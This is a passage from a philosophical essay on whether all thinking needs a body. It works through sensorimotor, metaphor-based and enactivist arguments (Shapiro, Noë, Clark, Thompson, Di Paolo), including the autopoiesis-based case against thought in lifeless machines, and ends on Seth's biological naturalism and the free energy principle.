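The same problem affects the experiments. Suppose later studies prove Glenberg right that people use the motor system to understand verbs. His explanation is that cognition evolved to serve effective action, so it has to take the body into account. A mole, for example, can't escape a predator by flying. This is a plausible reason to expect evolved animals to rely heavily on systems for moving and sensing when they think, but it would be just as plausible if other kinds of thinker were possible. The better it explains the human findings, the less those findings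 support the general claim that all thinking needs a body. Barsalou seems to accept a limit of this kind. He has defended one of the strongest versions of the view that human concepts are sensory, but according to Chalmers, he allows that AI systems might have non-sensory concepts.

To raise the likelihood ratio, we would need evidence that would be surprising if bodiless thinkers were possible. For example, researchers might find a mechanism that any thinker must have and show that it needs a body. Suppose they found strong signs of such a mechanism, and we judged the chance of finding them to be 50 percent if G is true but only 5 percent if G is false. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and someone who began with 30 percent confidence in G should move to about 81 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a single finding of this kind could change our confidence in G much more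 than a billion further examples of people with bodies.

To show that all thinking needs a body, researchers would have to explain what the mechanism contributes to thinking and why nothing else could contribute the same thing. Finding the mechanism in every human being would not be enough, as the example of jade showed. An argument that symbols have no meaning until perception and action connect them to the world would be of the right kind if it were sound, because it concerns what meaning requires and does not depend on any peculiarity of human brains.

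## Arguments from how perception and concepts work

Some philosophers, psychologists and linguists base their arguments on what seeing is or what it takes to have a concept, as well as on experiments with volunteers. Their arguments could apply to anything that sees or has concepts, human or not.

Thought reflects the body in some ways that are too obvious to need an argument. Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, gives the example of knowing how to row. For most people this means knowing how to row with oars, arms and legs, so it would be no surprise that a creature without limbs doesn't know it. It would be more surprising if the body played a part in abilities that don't seem to be about the body, such as judging how far away a tree is, seeing that a line is straight or understanding happiness.

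### Seeing with a moving head

When a person moves her head from side to side, nearby things seem to shift more than distant ones. This effect is parallax, and the visual system uses it to judge distance. In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), which Clark quotes at length, Lawrence Shapiro uses facts like this to attack the "separability thesis", the idea that a humanlike mind could exist in a very unhumanlike body. His argument goes roughly as follows:

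1. Human beings judge depth partly by moving their heads and eyes.
2. These movements are steps in the process of seeing, and not merely aids to it.
3. So a complete description of human vision has to mention the human head and eyes.
4. So an organism with a non-human body would have a non-human kind of vision.

Most people would accept the first step. To support the second, Shapiro compares head movements with processes that vision scientists already count as parts of seeing, such as working out shape from shading. He makes a similar point about hearing, which relies on where the ears sit on the head. He concludes that psychology cannot be "body-neutral", meaning it cannot treat the mind as a program that would be the same in any body.

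Clark points out that "human vision needs a human body" could mean several things. It might mean only that the brain's procedures for seeing take advantage of human heads and eyes, which is true and which a functionalist can accept. It might also mean that a creature needs eyes like ours to judge distances as we do. Clark thinks this is false. He imagines a creature, Flicker, whose single eye darts rapidly from one side of its face to the other. With some changes to its brain, Flicker could collect two views in turn and calculate depth by the same basic method as we do, much as a fast computer that does one thing at a time can imitate one that does many at once.

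Or it might mean that nothing without our eyes could have an experience of depth that *feels* like ours. Flicker doesn't refute this, because matching our calculations might not be enough to match our experience.

### Knowing what movement will do

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë offer a theory that addresses how experience feels. They start by asking why seeing is so different from hearing, since the nerves from the eye and the ear both carry electrical pulses, and nothing in the pulses themselves makes some visual and others auditory.

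They compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic*. A sea monster mixes up the cables, so the lights and dials on the control panel no longer make sense. The engineers can press buttons and watch what changes until they can tell which lights belong to sensors on the outside of the vessel and which levers move it.

O'Regan and Noë think that the senses differ in how their signals change when the body moves. When a person walks forwards, the image on her retina expands, and when she blinks, it goes blank. Blinking doesn't affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies, and on their theory, perceiving is using practical knowledge of them. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) gives the example of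 a blind person who gets to know a cluttered space bit by bit by tapping around it.

Sighted people have used this knowledge for so long that they rarely notice it. O'Regan and Noë retell the story of an eighteenth-century boy who gained his sight at 13 or 14. When he saw his father's portrait in a locket, he was astonished that a large face could fit into so small a space.

O'Regan and Noë's example of a straight line shows how detailed the knowledge is supposed to be. When someone looks at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image falls along a great arc of the retina, which is curved like the inside of a ball. If she then looks at a point above the line, the image moves to a different arc, which would be curved if the retina were flattened out. The usual explanation for why the line still looks straight is that the brain corrects the distortion. O'Regan and Noë think no correction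 is necessary and propose that she sees the line as straight because she knows, in practice, that a straight line's image changes in just this way as her eyes move up.

If her eyes move *along* the line instead, the image slides along itself and covers the same receptors. This would happen whatever the shape of the eye. Even a creature with a corrugated retina, whose image of the line was wiggly, would get an unchanging signal as its gaze moved along the line, if the line was long enough. So this regularity comes from the line itself, while the other depends on having a round eye.

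If perceiving is knowing how sensation changes with movement, and many of these changes depend on the perceiver's body, then a creature with a different body must know different things to perceive. Noë concluded in his 2004 book *Action in Perception*: "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours."

The theory requires a perceiver to know what movement would do, but not to be moving. O'Regan and Noë say that a paralysed person can see, provided that she once had some control over what reached her eyes.

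### Concepts of front and back

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue from concepts. People mostly look and walk in the direction they face, so the difference between front and back matters to them constantly. In *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), in a passage that Clark quotes, Lakoff and Johnson imagine a planet where every being is a uniform, stationary sphere, floating in some medium and perceiving equally in all directions. They say such beings "would have no concepts of front and back".

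The second stage of Lakoff and Johnson's argument extends this to abstract thought. We use concepts that come from the body to understand things that aren't bodily. For example, English speakers describe happiness as up and sadness as down when they say that their spirits rose or that they feel low. According to Lakoff and Johnson, people also reason in these terms, so the shape of the body affects how we think about abstract subjects. Shapiro infers that organisms without bodies like ours would use other metaphors for happiness and sadness, and that the two concepts would therefore mean something different to them.

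The example of the spheres makes the first stage plausible. Because every being on the planet is a sphere, none of them could learn the idea of a front by watching an animal with a face. But Clark replies that what a learner can get from experience depends on the surroundings and on how the brain processes its inputs, as well as on the body, and that a difference in one can make up for a difference in another. If the spheres floated in a steady current, for instance, they might distinguish upstream from downstream and build metaphors on that distinction.

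The second stage has a further difficulty, because someone who thinks of happiness as up also knows that taking a lift to the tenth floor won't cheer her up. She must therefore know something about happiness that she didn't get from the idea of height, or she couldn't tell which parts of the metaphor to ignore. Clark notices a related problem. Shapiro describes the other organisms as having metaphors for *happiness and sadness*, which suggests that they share these ideas with us, but then says the ideas would mean something else. Metaphors may well influence how people think about happiness, but this doesn't show that the concept consists of them.

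### Minds like ours and other minds

If all of these arguments succeed, they show that human-style vision needs human-style eyes, that perceiving exactly as we do needs a body like ours, and that our stock of metaphors belongs to creatures with our shape. Each of these conclusions is a version of the likeness claim.

Let Mx mean "x has a mind like ours" and Cx mean "x has a body like ours". The likeness claim is then □∀x (Mx → Cx). The general claim, as before, is □∀x (Tx → Bx), which says that necessarily everything that thinks has a body. Anything with a body like ours has a body, so we could get from the likeness claim to the general claim by adding □∀x (Tx → Mx), which says that necessarily everything that thinks has a mind like ours. But Shapiro's reason for thinking that different bodies go with different minds doesn't support this premise. If he is right, a snake's mind differs from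 ours because its body does, so there are at least two kinds of mind.

The extra premise is even less plausible if "like ours" refers to vision. People blind from birth think perfectly well, so thought cannot require seeing as sighted people do. Lakoff and Johnson ask which concepts their floating spheres, which can perceive, would have. The example makes sense only if a creature without a front can have a mind.

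O'Regan and Noë make an argument that seems to apply to any perceiver, human or not. Ned Block, a philosopher who works on consciousness, had objected that someone paralysed and almost completely blind would have so little to know about movement and sensation that a programmer could put it all into a laptop, yet the laptop would see nothing. O'Regan and Noë replied that this knowledge is practical, and that it is difficult to see how a machine without a body could have it.

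They make this claim about perceiving, though, and don't extend it to thinking. In the same reply, they list the laptop's lack of thought as a separate reason why it would not see. They then imagine giving it understanding and a body that works somewhat like ours, and say that this robot would probably be conscious. If understanding and a body are separate things, their theory gives no reason why a machine could not have understanding alone.

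### Cause or part?

Block also thinks that Noë is wrong about human beings. In a 2005 review of *Action in Perception*, he argued that Noë had mistaken a cause of experience for a part of it. Having a body and moving it skilfully affects what a person experiences, but Block holds that it does so by affecting the brain. On his view, the same experience would occur if the right pattern of brain activity came about in some other way, even in a brain with no body.

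Noë's own example of an aeroplane taking off illustrates the worry. A passenger can seem to see the plane's nose rise in her field of view, even though she tilts back with the plane and the nose stays where it was relative to her eyes. It looks higher because the balance organs in her inner ear have detected the tilt. Noë takes this to show that visual experience depends on how our bodies happen to work. Clark agrees that the body affects the experience but sees no sign that it is *part* of the experience, and Block could explain the example entirely by the inner ear's effect on the brain.

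Clark has similar doubts about the straight line. Brains like ours may store information about straightness by storing information about what happens when the eyes move. That would explain how certain creatures come to see straight lines, but a different creature might do it another way.

Critics of O'Regan and Noë pointed out that dreamers have vivid experiences while lying still with their eyes closed. O'Regan and Noë concede that brain activity is enough to produce a dream, since the dreamer's brain still holds the relevant knowledge, though they expect dreams to be less stable than waking life because there is no world to check. This concession is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience consists of dealings between a body and its surroundings. A defender could reply that the brain must have acquired its knowledge through a body, but Block can accept that, since it is a claim about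 where the ability came from.

The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli defend Noë differently. Block asks for the smallest set of conditions that would guarantee an experience in any possible case, and he takes Noë to be saying that this set includes the active body. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), Thompson and Cosmelli say they think this misreads Noë, because enactive theories offer a framework for explaining perception, not a metaphysical thesis. The enactive theorist first tries to describe perceiving correctly, as a relationship in which a perceiver and the world act on each other. She then looks for the mechanisms behind that relationship and finds that she can't specify them by describing only the brain, just as nobody could explain a tennis rally by describing only one player.

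This is a sensible way to defend a research programme, but it creates a problem for anyone defending the general claim that all thinking needs a body. Thompson and Cosmelli say that what is merely conceivable tells us "virtually nothing of interest" about how to explain consciousness, and a neuroscientist may well agree. But a single possible thinker without a body would refute the general claim, so its defenders cannot set such cases aside.

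They also admit, following the philosopher Susan Hurley, that Block's view and theirs could both be true. It may be impossible for two creatures with the same brain states to have different experiences, as Block believes, even if brain and body depend on each other so closely that scientists can only explain them together. The best explanation of human experience would then always mention the body, but whether experience is possible without one would still be an open question.

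So defending Noë from Block in this way means giving up the kind of claim that could have ruled out bodiless minds. Anyone who insists on the stronger, metaphysical version still has to answer Block's objection. An intermediate position is that the laws of nature prevent anything without a body from having experiences. Thompson and Cosmelli's argument that a brain could not function without something very like a body could support that position, at least for beings with brains. Even then, the position would be about consciousness rather than thought as such.

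### Copying coloured blocks

Extended functionalists can accept all this evidence about the body and still deny that flesh contributes anything special. One of Clark's main examples of their approach is an experiment on how people copy a pattern.

Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, showed people a screen with three areas: a pattern of coloured blocks (the model), a supply of loose blocks, and an empty workspace. Participants copied the model by using a mouse to move blocks from the supply to the workspace, while a device tracked their eyes. The only instruction was to work as fast as possible. Pelz, in *Visual Representations*, describes a version with real blocks on a sloping board, with eight in the model and twelve in the supply.

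Most people could memorise two blocks at a time and copy an eight-block model after four looks. Participants instead looked at the model as many as 18 times. For a typical block they looked at the model, picked up a block of the right colour, looked at the model *again*, and only then put the block down. Apparently they used the first look to get the colour and the second to get the position. They sometimes left out one or both looks, which was quicker:

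| Sequence for one block | Time | What the person must already remember |
|---|---|---|
| Look at model, pick up, look at model, put down | 3.0 s | Nothing |
| Pick up, look at model, put down | 2.5 s | Colour |
| Look at model, pick up, put down | 2.0 s | Position |
| Pick up, put down | 1.5 s | Colour and position |

The slowest sequence was the most common for all seven participants, although they were trying to be fast. They usually did not work entirely from memory until the last block or two. Ballard and colleagues concluded that holding things in memory takes effort, and that people prefer to look again when looking is easy.

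The researchers tested this by making it harder to look. When they moved the model and the workspace 70 degrees apart, participants looked at the model an average of 1.0 times per block instead of 1.3, and so relied more on memory. The researchers then considered whether people looked again simply because their eyes had time to spare while their hands moved. If so, they should have looked just as often when all the blocks were the same colour. But they looked only 0.7 times per block, because they could remember whole shapes.

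In a further test, with three participants, the computer changed the colour of a block in the model while the participant's eyes were moving towards it. A change made before the participant had picked up the next block lengthened the look by only about 50 milliseconds, even when the changed block was the next one to copy. A change made after she had picked up the block lengthened it by 129 milliseconds. This fits the idea that people remember a block's colour only from the moment they need it. Luo and Franchak (2022) cite later research in which the balance between moving and remembering also depended on factors including time pressure, the cost of mistakes and previous training.

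Ballard and colleagues compare a shift of gaze to a computer changing which part of its memory it is using. Clark thinks this comparison makes the experiment a good example of extended functionalism. On this view, the eye movements belong to the problem-solving process because they fetch information at the right moment, and it does not otherwise matter that an eye makes them.

### Ada, Adder and Odder

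If what matters is the job a body does, a different body might do the same job. Clark illustrates this with three imaginary accountants. Ada, a human, is very good with long tables of figures. She runs her eyes down the columns, scribbles intermediate results on a pad and looks back at them when she needs them, so she doesn't have to hold everything in her head.

Adder is a snakelike creature lying on a large touch screen. It wriggles to make symbols appear elsewhere on the screen, and reads them by touch, in something like Braille. Adder follows the same procedure as Ada, and divides the work between its brain and its surroundings in the same way. Odder also follows the procedure, but does some of the steps in its head that Ada and Adder do by writing and reading. According to the extended functionalist, all three may be in the same mental states as far as accounting is concerned.

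Clark chose a snake because Shapiro had denied that snakelike creatures could share our kind of mind. He thinks Shapiro moves too quickly from one claim to another:

1. Bodily structures and actions can take part in the processing of information.
2. They play such a special role that the same mental state requires the same bodily structures and actions.

Clark accepts that bodily movements can take part in thinking, but denies that it follows that the same thinking requires them. Beads take part in a calculation on an abacus, but someone with a pencil can carry out the same calculation. To establish that the movements are required, Shapiro would have to show that they contribute something besides their place in the procedure.

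Ada, Adder and Odder all have bodies, so none of them is an example of thought without one. But if Odder can do some of the steps internally, it is hard to see why another accountant couldn't do all of them internally. That accountant would still need to receive the figures and report the result, but a cable could do that. Clark doesn't go this far. He is inclined to define a body by its role in sensing and acting, so the answer would depend partly on what counts as a body.

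Shapiro could object that accounting is a convenient example, since nobody thinks adding up a column is a rich experience. Seeing figures on a pad must be very different from feeling them under one's belly. Clark grants that someone might settle the disagreement by saying that the details of the body matter to conscious experience but not to thinking in general. But he doubts that they matter to experience as much as Noë believes.

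### Sensorimotor chauvinism

In a commentary published with O'Regan and Noë's 2001 article, Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio accused them of "sensorimotor chauvinism". If experience consists in knowing exactly how sensation changes with movement, then even tiny bodily differences should change the experience. Clark and Toribio imagine a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Its sensations would arrive a little sooner, but Clark and Toribio see no reason to assume that the world would *look* any different to it. People cannot tell some physically different colours apart, and some differences in movement might be just as undetectable. Clark and Toribio also suspect that conscious vision mainly serves memory, planning and reasoning, which could filter out small differences.

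O'Regan and Noë answer that it depends on how finely we compare experiences. They point to a device by the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita that turns a camera's image into patterns of touch on the skin. These patterns change with movement in some of the same ways that visual images do, so at a coarse level the device gives its users a kind of sight, even though they don't rely on their eyes. At a fine enough level, O'Regan and Noë accept the charge and insist that a difference in the body makes a difference to experience. According to Clark, Noë later added that differently built creatures could have experiences similar enough for both to count as visual. But Noë maintained that nobody could have "the very same experience" without the same underlying bodily skills. Clark replies that this may be true, but he doesn't see why it has to be.

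Neither side can test whether two beings have exactly the same experience. But if Noë is right, the strict likeness claim is less impressive. No two people have eyes of exactly the same shape, so presumably no two people see a straight line in exactly the same way. If even two people don't meet the requirement of exact likeness, it is a poor reason for singling out snakes or machines. Under a standard loose enough for all people to count as alike, many other bodies might count as well.

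O'Regan and Noë agree with functionalists that it makes no difference what the nerve tissue is made of. Clark and Toribio had mentioned a ping-pong-playing robot that learns how its movements affect what its camera detects, and thought it implausible that such a robot sees anything. O'Regan and Noë say that this robot is too simple, and lacks the thoughts, concepts and language that would make it sensible to talk about its experiences. But they think a robot that used its mastery of movement in a thoughtful and adaptable way would have at least primitive visual experience.

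### Where a sound comes from

Clark thinks the body, or at least the capacity to use one, is part of some experiences. His test is whether we can imagine the experience staying the same without the capacity for action. We can in most of the examples so far, but apparently not in some cases that involve space.

The philosopher Pete Mandik asks us to imagine hearing a sound as coming from the left while having no idea how to turn towards it, point at it or walk to it. It is hard to say what "from the left" would then add to the sound. Gareth Evans had earlier argued that a sound acquires a direction for the organism that hears it only through a connection with behaviour. Rick Grush makes a similar point about rhythm. Someone who hears a siren as pulsating is ready to nod or tap a finger in time with it, and if she had no such ability at all, we might doubt that she heard the pulse.

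Clark also asks us to imagine creatures to whom the world looks upside down but who move around in it flawlessly. They plan and carry out difficult climbs, and nothing they do surprises them. He doubts that we can really imagine this, because "upside down" would then seem to mean nothing. Similarly, he concludes from work on remote-controlled equipment that people feel present wherever they can steer the sensors and act on what they find, even if their bodies are elsewhere.

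David Milner and Melvyn Goodale found evidence that conscious vision and the fine control of the hands use partly separate brain systems, which suggests that seeing where something is and reaching for it are less closely connected than they seem. Clark replies to this objection that a conscious experience of place only has to be closely connected to a readiness to act, and that other systems may be needed to carry out the action.

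He also requires only the readiness to turn, so someone who is temporarily paralysed can still hear where a sound comes from. That makes the claim easier to believe, but it also reduces the body's role, because the readiness might be stored entirely in the brain. Clark himself seems to have moved in this direction. Hanna reports in *Minding the Body* that Clark argued in a later paper that the machinery of conscious experience is probably all in the brain and nervous system.

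The argument also relies on what we can imagine, which may be limited because we have always had bodies. Perhaps a very different being could hear where a sound comes from without being able to act on it, even if we can't imagine how. I would be more persuaded by an account of what it takes for a listener to hear a sound as coming from a direction, which Evans at least tries to give.

If these arguments work, they apply to more than human beings. Any creature that hears a sound as coming from the left would need some capacity to act in space. But it would not need a body like ours, as Clark stresses. A snake, for example, can turn towards a sound. The arguments use the body to explain the experience of direction, so they do not cover thinking that has nothing to do with place, such as that of a being that worked out proofs in arithmetic and never experienced anything as near or far, left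 or right.

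## Arguments from what living things are

The arguments from eyes, heads and metaphors do not apply to a being that thinks only about arithmetic. An argument that did would have to start from something every thinker must share. Many enactivists, who regard cognition as an agent's activity in dealing with its environment, think this shared feature is life. On their view, thinking is an elaborate form of something even bacteria do to stay alive, and nothing could think without doing it. Of the arguments in the 4E literature, this one extends most directly beyond human beings, since it applies to Martians, machines and gods in the same way as to people.

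### How a cell produces itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production", to say what makes something alive. They looked at how a single cell keeps itself in existence rather than at reproduction, which is a poor test of life because a mule is alive but cannot reproduce. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce the molecules of its membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together, so the reactions can continue and produce more membrane. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts this with a factory, which turns raw materials into cars but does not produce itself.

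Varela also defined a wider category, autonomy. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Evan Thompson (2011) says that the processes in an autonomous system must depend on one another to continue, form a single unit, and determine how the system can interact with its environment. These processes don't have to be chemical, and in *Mind in Life* (2007) Thompson counts nervous systems and insect colonies as autonomous, along with cells. An autopoietic system is an autonomous system whose processes are chemical and produce its physical boundary.

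### A bacterium in sugar water

A system that produces itself can succeed or fail at it, so things can go well or badly. But Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, pointed out in 2005 that this difference is all or nothing. Suppose a cell falls apart when its energy store drops to a certain level. If the cell merely produces itself, it carries on until it reaches that level and then stops, behaving no differently near the limit than far from it.

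Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether its state is moving towards the limit and act to reverse the movement before reaching it. In the example, the cell would respond to whether e was rising or falling.

When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* looks for food, it swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction more or less at random. As it swims, it compares the current concentration of sugar with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it travels farther when heading towards the sugar than when heading away. Over many runs, it drifts towards the sugar.

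Thompson emphasises that sugar is food only in relation to an organism. The molecules would have the same structure in a beaker with nothing alive in it, but they would not nourish anything. Because the bacterium can use sugar to stay alive, more sugar is better for it than less, and it behaves accordingly. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism treats things around it as good or bad for its own continued existence.

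Real bacteria fit the theory less neatly than this suggests. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can barely use and ignores others that it uses readily. Its receptors can evidently steer it without any check on whether a chemical benefits it. Some bacteria also respond to changes in their own energy supply, which fits the theory better.

The last idea the argument needs is precariousness. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing its material, and it falls apart if it stops for long. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Thompson quotes, wrote that we attribute concern to a thing that exists in this way, and that its minimum concern is "to carry on being". Di Paolo calls such conditions precarious because the parts would run down without the activity of the whole. A computer can be left off for a year and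 still work when someone switches it on. The contrast is not absolute, since some cells survive freezing with their chemistry almost stopped.

### From staying alive to thinking

The argument from life to thought can now be set out in steps:

1. Thinking is a kind of cognition, and all cognition is sense-making.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system, as sense-making requires, only if the system's own existence is at stake.
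3. Only a body that produces itself has its existence at stake.
4. A self-producing body that makes sense of things is alive.
5. So only living bodies think.

For the first premise, Wheeler's *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011) quotes Thompson's *Mind in Life*, which describes cognition as conduct in relation to "meaning and norms" that a system brings forth itself. The second premise comes from Jonas and from Di Paolo's 2009 work on precariousness. For the third, Di Paolo argued in 2005 that adaptivity has to rest on autopoiesis, because otherwise an outside observer is reading sense-making into the system. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that a real sense-maker would have to produce its own sensors, its own means of acting and whatever links the two. The fourth follows from Thompson's account of life, which Wheeler summarises as autopoiesis plus cognition.

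Let Lx mean "x is alive". If the premises hold necessarily, they imply □∀x (Tx → Lx), or necessarily, everything that thinks is alive. Since every living thing, on this account, is a self-producing body, it also follows that all thinking needs a body. The argument would establish this general claim, which even a billion examples of embodied people could not, because it is about what it takes for anything to matter to anyone.

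The second premise is open to doubt. It implies that nothing could be good or bad for Aquinas's angels, because they cannot die. Yet an immortal being in constant pain seems easy to imagine, and the pain would surely be bad for it. People also care about many things besides survival, and a hunger striker may care about one of them more than survival. Enactivists can accept this, because they say only that a creature must have its existence at stake to have any concerns at all. Its later concerns may have little to do with survival. But if concerns can become that independent of survival, we need a reason to believe that they could not have begun in some other way.

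A candle flame is a problem for the third premise. Its heat melts and draws up the wax that fuels it, and a draught can put it out. Its existence seems to be at stake in the plain sense that the flame will go out unless it keeps itself going, although it makes neither its wax nor a membrane. Enactivists could deny that the flame has anything at stake, but they would then have to define "at stake" without simply including self-production.

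Wheeler raises a related question about what physical self-production adds. He imagines organisms whose building blocks are autonomous but not autopoietic. Those building blocks would still hold themselves together and regulate their dealings with the environment, so he sees no reason why they could not support minds just as well. Thompson replies that a cell is identified by the organisation of its network of processes, and that the membrane matters because it helps to maintain that organisation. This answers the suggestion that he is attached to a particular kind of boundary, but it doesn't show that the network has to be chemical.

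### Life as sufficient and life as necessary

Thompson's general thesis is that life and mind are deeply continuous, meaning that they share basic principles of organisation. This can support the claim that life is sufficient for mind, so that everything alive has a mind, or the different claim that life is necessary for mind, so that everything with a mind is alive. Only the second claim rules out a mind in a lifeless machine.

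Thompson opens *Précis of Mind in Life* by claiming that life is sufficient for mind: "Where there is life there is mind". Being a living organism, he writes, already involves a cognitive way of relating to the world. If so, a bacterium has a very simple mind. A robot might have a mind too, because the claim makes life sufficient for mind without making it necessary.

*Mind in Life* is less clear about whether cognition requires life. Wheeler points to passages where Thompson says that a system can be autonomous without being autopoietic. Since Thompson explains cognition by autonomy and adaptivity, these passages allow cognition without life. In another passage, Thompson says that minimal autonomy requires molecules organised "in the autopoietic way", which seems to rule this out. Wheeler thinks the first view is Thompson's considered one, and imagines a robot that is autonomous and adaptive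 but has no autopoietic parts. By Thompson's definitions, the robot would have cognition without being alive.

In his reply, Thompson admits he is unsure whether engineers could bypass autopoiesis and build an agent whose cycle of sensing and moving sustained itself. The agent would have to keep bringing about its own existence in difficult physical conditions, initiate its own interactions with the environment and generate the norms that govern them. Thompson said in 2011 that no existing robot met these criteria, and that it was hard to see how any could without something like a metabolism. He concludes that if none could, life is necessary for mind. Critics who cite him as having shown that a machine must be alive to think omit this condition.

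He also says that he would now word this differently, calling living "sense-making" and cognition one kind of sense-making, the kind found in perception, memory, imagination, the use of signs and conceptual thought. This change makes it easier to deny that bacteria think, and it means that life no longer guarantees cognition. It does not weaken the case for necessity, because the first premise requires only that all cognition is sense-making.

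Other biologically minded researchers make neither claim. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, recommend a "biogenic" approach, in which scientists start from the principles of biology and work up to human beings. They call this a choice of method and say that whether a machine could do the same things is "beside the point". Someone could follow their advice by studying bacteria and still expect machines to think.

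### What sort of truth is "cognition is sense-making"?

How much the argument proves depends on what kind of statement its first premise is. Thompson introduces the premise in *Mind in Life* with the words "cognition, in the present context, means the activity of sense-making". Read literally, this is a definition. It does not settle whether judging, wondering or seeing that a proof is sound is sense-making, so it leaves open whether a lifeless machine could think in the ordinary sense.

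The premise that thinking requires self-maintenance might be an empirical discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. Every creature that clearly thinks also regulates and maintains itself. But organisms would maintain themselves whether or not thinking required it, so researchers would need evidence from things that are not organisms. They might predict, for example, that a system with nothing at stake could never tell which facts are relevant to a problem, and then build such systems to test the prediction. If one of them could tell, that would count against the premise.

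The premise is most promising when read as a proposal about how to explain meaning. A thermometer reading means something to a nurse but not to the thermometer. Any theory of the mind has to explain this difference, and enactivists do so by saying that the nurse, unlike the thermometer, is a self-producing being with something to lose.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others instead explain what a signal is about by the history of signals like it. On their account, a signal in a frog's brain is about flies because similar signals helped the frog's ancestors to catch flies. When a passing pellet sets off the signal, the frog is mistaken. The account also easily explains why Adler's bacteria are making a mistake when they swim towards a useless chemical. It doesn't require the thing with the signal to be producing itself now. If selection or training by engineers can play the same part as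 natural selection, the thing need not be alive either.

Wheeler prefers an explanation based on information and representation, and he thinks Thompson's leaves out the hardest part. He expects a theory of continuity to start with features of life that are not mental and show how some living things developed minds from them. If all life is already cognitive, he says, the result is "something akin to panpsychism", the view that mind is everywhere in nature, and the origin of mind remains as puzzling as before. Thompson is willing to accept that all life is mind. He adds that mind is never simply added to life, since more complex forms of sense-making change the simpler ones. Human culture, for instance, affects almost everything about how our bodies take in and use food. Thompson's later distinction between sense-making and cognition partly answers Wheeler, but it also makes the gap more obvious,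 because he now needs to explain how sense-making developed into cognition.

None of these explanations is clearly better than the others. Even if the enactivist explanation best accounts for how cognition arose on Earth, cognition might also be able to arise in other ways.

### Survival as one goal among others

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, deny that survival has any special connection with intelligence. They define an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience, and embodiment as being present in physical space, as opposed to acting in a digital environment. Organisms needed intelligence, they say, because staying alive in a changing world is hard. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and argue that another goal of similar difficulty, in a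 rich enough digital environment, could require intelligence too.

Their example is a program that works on the internet. It uses files as memory and writes its own tools. A person tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The program sells code fixes and small pieces of software, works out which earn the most, and asks the person for help only with tasks like transferring money and passing identity checks.

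Enactivists would reply that the goal belongs to the person. If the program fails, the person is poorer, but nothing has gone badly for the program. Seth similarly says that organisms' goals typically arise within them, whereas people impose goals on AI agents.

The reply cannot depend on where a goal came from, because natural selection gave bacteria their tendency to swim towards sugar, and parents give their children many of their goals. In an exchange with Thompson, the philosopher Daniel Dennett maintained that we can explain organisms as we explain artefacts, by asking what they are designed for, as long as we remember that evolution designed them. Thompson agrees that this is often useful, but thinks it misses how organisms maintain themselves.

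That suggests a better version of the reply, in which a goal is an agent's own if pursuing it helps keep the agent in existence. An engineer could have the program deleted if it missed its target, but that would be a penalty someone had added, whereas a bacterium that finds no sugar starves because of how it works. Ma and Narayanan overlook this difference when they call survival just another goal. An organism can give up most of its goals and stay alive, but it has to keep maintaining itself.

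It is less clear that thinking requires goals of this kind. Ma and Narayanan say that an algorithm that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could still be intelligent. They treat the ability to set oneself new goals as a feature of humans, not of intelligence in general. So they and the enactivists are partly using different words for different things.

They disagree in substance about cases such as the judgement that 91 is not a prime number. An enactivist can fairly point out that a judgement can be right or wrong, so even arithmetic involves norms, and a theory of thinking has to say where those norms come from. But whether a judgement is right is a different question from whether it is good for the thinker. Someone who judges that 91 is prime has made a mistake even if it never harms her, and a comforting falsehood can help a person survive. Enactivists therefore have to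 show how the norms of arithmetic grow out of the norms of survival. To conclude that only living bodies think, they also have to show that such norms could not have come from anywhere else.

### Seth on consciousness and life

Seth defends a related view called biological naturalism, a term he takes from the philosopher John Searle. In Seth's version, only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He does not make the same claim about intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. A good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour might be intelligent, just as a computer that plays chess well is really playing chess. But Seth suspects that simulating consciousness would not produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anything wet.

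Seth's positive case begins with perception. He thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong, and that we experience its best guess about what is causing the signals. The brain also makes predictions about the body, mainly to control it. For example, a prediction about blood pressure can serve as a target that the body moves towards. Seth thinks moods and emotions feel good or bad because they are part of how the brain regulates the body.

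He then argues that even single cells must work to keep themselves intact. Neurons do this as well as send signals, and some of their apparently spontaneous firing may prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If so, there may be no clear division between what a brain does and what it is made of, and no separate program that an engineer could copy onto a computer.

To connect cells with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Let s be the signals a system receives, x their hidden causes, p the system's model of how the two are related, and q(x) its current guess about the causes. The variational free energy is

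F = −ln p(s) + D(q(x) ‖ p(x | s)).

The first term is large when the signals are improbable according to the model. The second measures how far the guess is from the best one the model allows and is never negative, so F cannot be smaller than the first term. A system can reduce F by improving its guess, or by acting so that it receives signals that are more probable according to the model. An organism's model assigns high probability to the temperatures and sugar levels at which the organism can live, so an organism that keeps F low tends to stay alive.

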